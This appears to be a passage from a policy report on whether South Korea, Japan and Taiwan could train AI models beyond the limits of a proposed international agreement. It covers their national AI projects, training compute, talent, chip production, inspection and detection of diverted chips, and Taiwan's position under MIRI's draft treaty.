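South Korea's planned $3.5 billion for a frontier AI model would be an equity investment, possibly in a new company, and private partners would have to match it, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, divides the money between 3.85 trillion won for about 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for data, enough for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The government plans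 to choose a lead developer by open tender, perhaps as early as February, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget, which should pay for this, on 2 December 2026 by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). The science ministry received slightly more than it had asked for, as Segye Ilbo's *과기정통부 2027년 예산 29.7조…정부 R&D 39.4조* shows.

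It is less certain whether the project got its full amount. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) lists 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent, but doesn't name the frontier project. SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* criticizes the ministry for publishing only about two pages of explanation. The chips and data in the September proposal came to 4.65 trillion won, so the approved sum is almost certainly the same money, perhaps after a small cut.

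Despite its name, the project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models rather than the strongest American ones. Its computing capacity suits that aim. If each Rubin is equivalent to four H100s, 10,000 Rubins would need about a year to repeat Grok 4's 2025 training run. Better algorithms would shorten that time, but the other laboratories will have them too.

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University suggests improving the existing Korean models instead of starting again, which he thinks could be faster. His suggestion seems right if speed is the aim, and it would also keep together the engineers who have just learned how these models fail.

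### Noetra and Japan's choice of robots

Japan's largest project is Noetra, a company whose core shareholders are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. It has 44 investors in all, many of them manufacturers. The economy ministry selected it for support in June 2026. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* puts the support at up to 1 trillion yen (about $6 billion) over five years, with around 390 billion yen in the first year, some of it for partner organisations.

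Noetra wants to build AI that understands the physical world well enough to control robots, vehicles and factory machines. According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), it plans to:

- start with a model for language and reasoning in the year to March 2027, on computers it rents from Japanese providers;
- begin building its own computing centre in April 2027 and open it in June 2028, with about 27,500 Rubin GPUs;
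- have a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028;
- reach what it calls "Real-world Native AI", with a grasp of physical properties such as space, in fiscal 2030.

The computing centre would be nearly three times as large as the one South Korea plans for its frontier project. On the same assumptions, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over four months. Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure* says the centre will be able to train models with around a trillion parameters. So from mid-2028 the hardware would suit a general language model as well as one for robots, and Noetra plans to build a language model in its first stage.

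Noetra's weakness is probably its staff. It has borrowed its engineers from its shareholders, the research institute AIST and the AI company Preferred Networks. They have worked on many projects, but none at the frontier, and they have to learn to work together while their careers remain with the organisations that lent them.

### Other Japanese developers

Several Japanese organisations have trained language models from scratch. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has built one with about 460 billion parameters. Preferred Networks makes a family called PLaMo. The telecoms company NTT keeps its model, tsuzumi 2, to about 30 billion parameters so that customers can run it on a single GPU.

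Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that two former Google researchers helped found, is better known abroad. One of them, Llion Jones, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design used in nearly all current language models. Much of Sakana's early work combined existing open-weight models into better ones, which takes little computing. This research is useful for a country short of chips, but it doesn't provide experience with very large training runs.

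The best-documented Japanese run came from LLM-jp, a project led by the National Institute of Informatics. A standard estimate of the computation in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. In December 2024 LLM-jp released a model with 172 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens. That gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half a percent of Grok 4's estimated total but more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A Japanese academic project has therefore already carried out a run that a strict agreement would forbid.

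### TAIDE and the Taiwanese companies

Taiwan's government began its own language model project, TAIDE, in 2023, with a budget of about $7 million. It wanted a model that wrote traditional Chinese and reflected Taiwanese usage, because Chinese models use the mainland's vocabulary and give Beijing's position on political questions. The project adapted existing models instead of training from scratch. It built its early versions on Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), and a 2025 version on Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion).

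Private developers have also mostly adapted foreign models, but at a larger scale. The chip designer MediaTek based its Breeze models on France's Mistral and later on Llama. Researchers at National Taiwan University worked with several companies to adapt a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Foxconn, which assembles AI servers for much of the world, adapted another Llama model of that size to make FoxBrain. It said in March 2025 that the work had taken about four weeks on 120 H100s, which is fifteen servers. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit in MIRI's draft and several thousand times less than Grok 4 used.

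The rule that disqualified Naver from the Korean contest would also have excluded all of these models. They still suit their purpose, because adapting an American model is by far the cheapest way to get one that handles traditional Chinese well. The work also gives engineers practice in data preparation and post-training. They learn much less about the long first stage of training, where a mistake can waste months of work on thousands of chips.

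### People, pay and money

Experienced people are scarcer than money. South Korea's frontier project has a serious budget of $3.5 billion in public funding, which could double if private partners match it in full. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, some $5 billion of it on research and training, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since.

According to the same estimate, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and unreleased models, not for the final training runs of the models it sold. The training times given earlier cover only one large run, so a state that budgeted from them would leave out the trials engineers use to work out how to set up that run.

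The difference in pay is much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards to its roughly 4,000 employees averaged about $1.5 million each in 2025. In the first round of the Korean contest, the government offered each team about $1.4 million in total to recruit researchers from abroad, slightly less than the average award to one OpenAI employee, and only Upstage accepted.

South Korea's other talent programmes aim to train more people. The 2026 budget plan set aside 1.4 trillion won to train 11,000 AI specialists and offered the best of them stipends of a million won a month, about $720, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Government allocates 10.1 trillion won for AI in budget* (2025). The 2027 proposal included 25 billion won to train generative AI researchers. These programmes should give Korean companies more competent engineers in a few years, but they won't bring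 back people who have run frontier training projects in California.

The Bank of Korea estimated in 2025 that about 11,000 Koreans with AI skills, or 16% of the country's AI workforce, worked abroad. It also found that AI skills raised pay by about 6% in South Korea, compared with 25% in the United States. Comparable estimates for Japan and Taiwan are hard to find. Taiwanese model developers also have to compete with TSMC, MediaTek and Nvidia's local offices for the same graduates.

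### Starting from an open-weight model

A state doesn't have to repeat all this work, though. Anyone in Taipei, Seoul or Tokyo can download Kimi K3 today and have a better model than any Korean team has made. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate terms, but a government that was already breaking an international agreement would be unlikely to comply. Kan and colleagues warn that developers may publish fewer models in future, but developers can't recall the models that people have already copied.

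Starting from an open model saves less computation than one might expect. If the forbidden model needs *m* times as much computation as the open one, the saving is at most 1/*m* of the total. If frontier runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a state aiming one year ahead of the best open model would save at most a fifth to a quarter, and one aiming two years ahead at most about a twentieth.

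This assumes that the next step needs a larger training run. If a state could reach the forbidden capability by post-training alone, it would save far more, because the most expensive part of training is already done in the open model. K-EXAONE 2.5 is some evidence that eight weeks of post-training can achieve a lot, but LG was catching up with abilities that other developers had already demonstrated, and it chose the tests used to measure its progress.

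An open model also saves developers a lot of learning, because it comes with a working design and often a technical report on how its makers trained it. But the weights don't include the training data, the failed experiments or the software that kept thousands of chips working together. Engineers have to learn how to keep that many chips working by running large clusters. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would stop about every half-hour, and the 380,000 that Taiwan might power would stop about every eight minutes.

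The Korean teams have each worked with around a thousand government GPUs, so even the smaller Taiwanese cluster would be about a hundred times larger than what they are used to. A single training run across all of its accelerators would be a serious risk for a first attempt. The teams could instead split the accelerators into smaller groups for experiments or for running models, where mistakes would matter much less.

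Open models can increasingly do some of the engineering, such as writing training software and tracing faults, and a state with a million accelerators could run a great many copies. The most uncertain question in the fourth premise is how much missing experience these copies could replace. They will probably replace more of it as the models improve, which would help latecomers.

### Hiring a team

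The most direct way to fill the gap is to recruit people who have already built frontier models, and xAI is the best example. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, after the largest training run known at the time. China's DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, took under two years to produce models close to the American frontier. It hired mostly in China, but its parent company already owned thousands of Nvidia chips and had people who knew how to use them.

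Newcomers can therefore reach or get near the frontier in about two years. But both companies did so in an open market. A government in breach of an agreement would be asking foreign researchers to risk sanctions or prosecution at home, and many would refuse whatever it paid. It would do better to recruit before the breakout, through an ordinary company, and to start with its own citizens abroad. That would be legal and not very suspicious, since South Korea already pays companies to do it.

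If an agreement froze AI at today's level, South Korea would need about one to two years from now to train a model beyond the limit, given enough chips. Japan would need about the same or slightly longer, and Taiwan would need at least two years unless it hired a team first. These figures are reasonable guesses. Each country could build data centres during the same period, so for South Korea the two delays might overlap almost completely.

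### What they can't do and what they haven't tried

Some of the gap comes from decisions that a government could reverse. Japan's SoftBank was willing to pay for a frontier laboratory, but it invested in OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. It put in about $30 billion in 2025, roughly five times the public money that Noetra may get over five years. It is even clearer that Taiwan had not seriously tried to build a frontier model, since it spent $7 million on TAIDE while TSMC earned $23.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

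Noetra focuses on robots partly by choice and partly because the United States and China are ahead in general language models. Its president, Hironobu Tamba, says he wants to offer the world a third option besides American and Chinese AI, but 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) describes the strategy as a response to the two countries' lead and enormous spending. Japan has decades of factory data that few rivals can match, so specialising makes commercial sense whether or not it could have competed in general models.

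South Korea is the only one of the three states that has tried to reach the frontier, and its results are the best evidence of an inability to do so, though its teams lacked chips as well as experience. LG AI Research still says it will finish a model with frontier-level performance by January 2027. Its co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, defends the move to a larger model as necessary to compete with the leaders (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). If that model scores close to Kimi K3 in independent tests, the estimate of one to two years for South Korea would be too long.

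## What chip production is worth under an international AI agreement

The fifth premise is that a state can finish its breakout before others stop it. This depends partly on the agreement, which sets how many chips other states may keep, who inspects the factories and whether the factories may run. A factory adds little to breakout capacity if the agreement limits only training. It adds more once inspectors control existing chips, though they would then be inside the factory too. It could add the most if production has stopped everywhere and one state restarts before the others.

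### If the agreement limits training but not chips

The simplest agreement would cap the size of training runs without restricting the chip trade. TSMC would keep shipping accelerators, and its customers would use them to run the models they already had. The states with the largest data centres would then have the most breakout capacity.

Take a rival with five million H100-equivalents already installed (an invented figure). It could perform 10^27 operations in six days. If Taiwan started from nothing and kept everything it made, the time it would need to match the rival's total computation is

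$$t = \frac{2S}{f}$$

where *S* is the rival's stock and *f* is Taiwan's flow. At the low estimate of 1.8 million H100-equivalents a month, this is about five and a half months, even with unlimited memory and electricity. With the real delays in building data centres, a small Taiwanese breakout would take nine to 14 months. The rival could resume its own training as soon as it noticed, and would finish first.

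A chip factory matters even less if the limit on training is strict. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 review compares four proposals that set numerical limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each already have far more chips than they would need to exceed the lowest limit.

Chip production has a larger effect on everyone else's breakout time. In Gan's model, growing computing capacity shortens the time a cheating country needs to catch up, so the other side needs more monitoring to deter it. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months, when catch-up time has fallen to just under seven months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

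Gan assumes how much each country values winning and safety, so the exact months mean little. But the problem is serious for long pauses. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China pause frontier development for five years from 2035. If factories stopped adding chips, the cheating country in Gan's model would need at least 12 months whenever it began. Ordinary exports from Taiwan and South Korea could therefore do more to undermine a long pause than a breakout by either of them.

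### If inspectors follow every new chip

The November 2025 draft from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers chips as well as training. The United States and China would run the agreement together through an Executive Council, and chip-producing states would have to accept these rules:

- Within 120 days, each state moves every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors can visit.
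- Inspectors track new AI chips from the factories that make the logic and HBM, through packaging and assembly, until someone installs them at a declared site.
- A factory that inspectors can't monitor stops making AI chips.
- The Council can cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year.
- Nobody sells or transfers machines for making AI chips, even to another member, unless both the United States and China approve.

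Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The draft estimates that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach its training limit. This is shorter than the five years given earlier because the draft assumes less precise arithmetic and a more efficient training run.

The production cap is meant to stop states from building up enough capacity for a quick breakout, but it would only partly do so. If the Council held Taiwan to a tenth of its present output, the accelerators on its production lines would fall from 2.1 million H100-equivalents to about 210,000 on the low estimate, which is still enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in five months. Taiwan would also still have the idle packaging machines, ready to return to full speed.

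Changing the chips themselves could do more. The draft mentions hardware locks that would stop a chip from working unless several governments kept renewing its licence. Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can run models but not train them. Seizing such chips would do little to help a state break out. The state might try to make some without the lock, but it would have to change the design and then wait months for new wafers. However, no existing lock could withstand a determined government, and the draft cites an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop.

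### Why production is easier to control than hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse at monitored sites, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They conclude that the first two remain feasible even if the limit on computation falls, but the search for undeclared chips eventually fails. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

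New production is easier to follow because it passes through so few places. If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether.

A secret factory is an even less likely route. It would need EUV machines from ASML, which knows who has them. It would also need a lot of electricity, regular deliveries of gases and chemicals, and engineers whose employers would notice them leave. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret production of frontier chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so for some years. Even if simpler chips became good enough, a factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

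The review covers only technical feasibility, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles, disputes over sovereignty, and what governments would do after finding a violation. Those omissions matter a great deal for Taiwan, where the hard part may be agreeing on who is allowed into the factory.

### How inspectors would notice a diverted shipment

Secretly diverting chips would be slower than openly keeping them, but harder to detect. If inspectors could account for 99% of the accelerators Taiwan makes, the missing 1% would be 9,000 a month on the low estimate. After a year, the missing chips would have the computing power of 216,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months. If inspectors could account for 99.9%, a year's missing chips would take almost four years to finish the same run.

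Inspectors should be able to do better than 99%. Uranium is a bulk material that they have to weigh and sample, with some error each time, but accelerators are separate objects with serial numbers. Each accelerator also contains several stacks of HBM, so inspectors could compare the number of stacks arriving from South Korea with the number of accelerators leaving Taiwan. And while chips are scarce, customers would complain about missing deliveries.

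The best way for a factory to hide AI chips is probably to report working ones as faulty and keep them, since yields vary from week to week. The draft treats defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. This rule is among those for existing chips, but it would also need to apply on the production line.

A state that got the chips past inspectors would still need somewhere to run them. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection with training times at the rate used earlier.

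| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | Over 800 years | Poor: it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 83 years | Poor: its cooling looks like a hotel's or supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Good from satellites, unless the state conceals it well |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Very good, and concealment is difficult |

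The evidence for the satellite result is thin. It comes mainly from one open-source project to recognise data centres in images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably detect data centres more reliably.

The table shows how much the training limit affects whether a state could hide a breakout. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a state would need a site so large that others would probably find it before the run ended. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a site too small to find could finish a prohibited run within a month. But a breakout of that size doesn't need a chip factory, because a thousand chips are easy to buy or smuggle. The draft cites a belief that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Diverted production is therefore most useful for the large runs that are hardest to hide.

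### Whether others could act in time

Under the draft, a state accused of a violation such as a breakout has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council then orders an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines add up to about a week, plus the time the Council takes to decide. But both the United States and China have to agree to an inspection, so the United States could protect an ally by refusing.

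A week is quick enough for nearly all of the breakouts considered. A small breakout would take Taiwan nine to 14 months, most of it spent building or converting a data centre, and South Korea would need at least 14 months to train on its own chips. American pressure on one of their nuclear programmes took about a year to work, so even slow diplomacy might succeed. Governments could also act sooner by stopping deliveries of HBM or gas.

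The exception is a state that has already built the data centre. If Taiwan had enough empty, powered halls for all the accelerators in the low estimate, the training run would take two weeks. The Council's procedure would take one of those weeks before anyone imposed a sanction. Inspectors should therefore monitor chip factories and also look for unused electricity and cooling elsewhere in the country, although the draft covers chips in much more detail than power.

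The draft also permits force as a last resort, including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on computing sites. A strike on a data centre could stop a training run any time before someone copied the finished model. So the fifth premise fails for a large breakout that begins with construction, unless other governments detect it and decide not to act. The premise is plausible only for a state that has already prepared everything but the final step.

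### If production stops

A halt to AI chip production wouldn't necessarily leave the factories idle, because the same lines make phone and computer processors. The draft describes AI chips as easy to tell apart from these processors by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits, so a government could stop production of AI chips and allow the rest. TSMC's logic factories and South Korea's factories for ordinary memory would keep running. The idle lines would mostly be those that stack HBM and package accelerators.

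Such a halt would leave most of Taiwan's breakout capacity intact. Engineers could reuse the old masks immediately. Since an accelerator takes more than five months to make, counting from the first wafer, technicians would have some time to restart the packaging lines. If the machines were in good condition and South Korea also restarted its HBM production, Taiwan could deliver finished accelerators again in about half a year.

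A halt that closed the logic factories too would take longer to reverse. Singal (2026), in *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop*, collects these recovery times, two of which are estimates by a consultant:

| Stoppage | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 2024 | About 70% of affected machines back within 10 hours |
| Seven-day strike at a 28 nm factory (estimate) | 2 weeks |
| Seven-day strike at a 3 nm factory (estimate) | 4 to 6 weeks |
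| Power failure at Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, 2021 | Offline for nearly a month |
| Fire at a factory of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas, 2021 | More than 3 months |

Restarting a chip factory is slow because engineers have to check each machine, run test wafers through it and inspect the results before using it for production. Wafers that were partway through the process when the factory stopped are often ruined, so the factory also has to wait for a new batch to pass through every step. When the chipmaker NXP lost electricity and other utilities in Austin in February 2021, it shut down completely there for the first time in more than 30 years and took weeks to get production going again.

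A planned closure does less damage. When Tower Semiconductor paused its factory in Newport Beach, California, it furloughed staff but kept the equipment in a "warm shutdown", according to Electronics360. In 2022 a subsidiary of Taiwan's UMC kept its lines running at 25–30% of capacity during a pandemic closure and lost only about two weeks of production, according to TrendForce's *UMC HJTC Resumes Operation, Wafer Input Loss at 2 Weeks and Manageable* (2022). A state wanting to keep its breakout capacity would ask for this kind of closure and could honestly call it routine maintenance.

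None of these stoppages lasted years, and there seems to be no public record of an advanced factory restarting after a stoppage that long. A new factory takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to figures from the engineering company Exyte that fansink reposted on an industry forum in *Building A Chipmaking Fab In The US Costs Twice As Much*. Restarting a well-maintained idle factory should be quicker, perhaps a year, since the building and machines are already there. Restarting an unmaintained one could take longer, especially if ASML refused to send parts.

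Skills may decay faster than machines during a pause in production. McKinsey's *Need to boost semiconductor fab efficiency?* says that the loss of experienced staff has weakened even older factories that never stopped running. Japan's loss of chip engineers, which left Rapidus dependent on IBM, is a stronger example. Iran, however, kept its experience with centrifuges. Chipmaking would probably lose more expertise than centrifuge work, because a good yield depends on thousands of people adjusting hundreds of steps every day. But most of those people would still be at work if TSMC kept making phone chips.

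### Why an idle factory could be worth so much

A halt by itself doesn't remove existing chips. As long as rivals have millions of them in use, a state that restarts its factory faces the same problem as before. This changes if the agreement also removes those chips, or if they wear out, which takes a few years according to the draft.

Without any stock, the time a state needs for a training run depends only on its flow. Using the formula from the first section with *S* set to zero, a run of *C* operations takes

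$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{rf}}$$

where *r* is the work one H100-equivalent does in a month. At Taiwan's low estimate, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about one month from the first deliveries, again assuming enough memory and electricity. Other states would have no large clusters with which to respond.

If restarting production takes half a year, the breakout time is seven months, and if it takes a year, the breakout time is 13 months. Both are well short of the September proposal's goal of two to three years. A longer breakout time would require dismantling the machines as well as stopping them. The draft estimates that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if everyone decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. MIRI's team still prefers to keep chips under inspection so that people can go on using current AI, and doesn't think the longer breakout time is clearly worth giving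 that up.

### Denial power

A chip-producing state can also lengthen other states' breakout times by refusing to supply them with chips, but this does not add to its own chip stock, data centres or experience.

Exports to China show how much blocking chip sales can limit a country's computing capacity. In January 2026 the United States changed its rules to allow more of these exports. The research group CNAS (2026) calculated that if Washington approved every sale the new rule allowed, China would gain computing capacity equal to 2.3 million H200s, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make. Blocking those sales would leave China with about a third of the new capacity it could otherwise get. TSMC makes the H200's processor, so Taiwan could in principle block those sales too.

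Cutting off chip supplies works slowly against a state that already has many chips, because it only stops the stock from growing. It can also become less effective once used. The World Economic Forum (2025) published an interview arguing that blanket restrictions push China to become self-sufficient faster, and that China will keep building its own industry even if exports resume. South Korea similarly replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, on a small scale. The power to cut off supplies may therefore be most useful as a threat that is never carried out.

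The draft agreement depends on members refusing to supply chips and chipmaking machines to states outside it. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would do most of the refusing. The producers could also restrain one another, since Taiwan needs Korean HBM and SK Hynix needs Taiwanese base chips. If either Taiwan or South Korea stayed in the agreement, a breakout by the other would be much harder.

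### Why the agreement needs the producers

Tracking chips from the factory requires permission to enter it, so the United States and China could agree on everything else and still have no inspectors at TSMC or SK Hynix. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI chips in a few countries reduces the number of governments that must participate. This concentration also gives each of those governments more bargaining power.

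The AI Futures Project's plan seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing capacity within roughly three years. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are part of the central problem. The criticism seems fair, because a plan that two superpowers enforce still needs the consent of the places where the chips are made, unless the superpowers intend to coerce them.

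South Korea and Japan have fairly good reasons to join. Neither has a frontier developer, so they would give up less than the United States under a limit on training. Under the draft, members could keep making and selling AI chips, while non-members would lose access to foreign chips and machines. The Council can also admit states with particular leverage over AI development, and South Korea could reasonably ask for a seat in return for access to its HBM factories.

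The costs depend mostly on how far the agreement restricts production. Tracking would be a minor burden, but a complete halt would end Samsung's and SK Hynix's HBM sales. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chip designs and better ways of making the chips. The same advances improve phone and computer processors, so a strict reading could halt work on TSMC's next generations of chips and end Rapidus's plans for AI chips before it produced any.

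A state leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. This would be a mild condition for a country with few factories, but Taiwan or South Korea would be giving up a large part of its economy, so neither could use a legal exit to break out. Some governments might refuse to join because of this condition alone.

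### Taiwan's decision

Taiwan can't simply sign the agreement, because China doesn't accept it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a sensible precedent, though TSMC matters more to the rest of the world than Taiwan's nuclear industry ever did.

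Many people in Taiwan believe that the chip factories deter a Chinese attack, since a war would cut off products that both China and the United States need, but nobody can test this safely. An agreement that only tracked chips would leave this "silicon shield" largely in place, because other countries would still depend on TSMC. A halt to AI chip production would weaken it, though the world would still need Taiwan's phone and computer processors. Dismantling the factories would remove whatever deterrence they provide, along with Taiwan's main industry.

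One provision might help Taiwan by slowing TSMC's move abroad, which many Taiwanese fear. It would let machines for making AI chips move only with approval from both the United States and China, so China could block new ones for TSMC's factories in Arizona. But China could also block any new machine that TSMC needed in Taiwan, and accepting that would be a major concession.

Inspection raises a similar difficulty, because the draft includes a promise to protect commercial secrets but also requires the inspecting body to pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would receive detailed reports on Taiwan's chip factories, the best in the world. If China then accused Taiwan of a violation, it could cite the agreement's provision for military action. The draft forbids using such action to annex territory, but Taiwan would have little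 reason to rely on that prohibition once an attack had begun.

Refusing to join would also be dangerous for Taiwan, because it would lose access to new EUV machines and defy the United States, which it needs for protection. The most realistic bargain is probably tracking without a halt, with inspectors who report on Taiwan to an international body and to Washington but not directly to Beijing. China would have to accept less access to TSMC than the draft gives it, and it would want some other assurance that Taiwan and the United States weren't hiding chips together.
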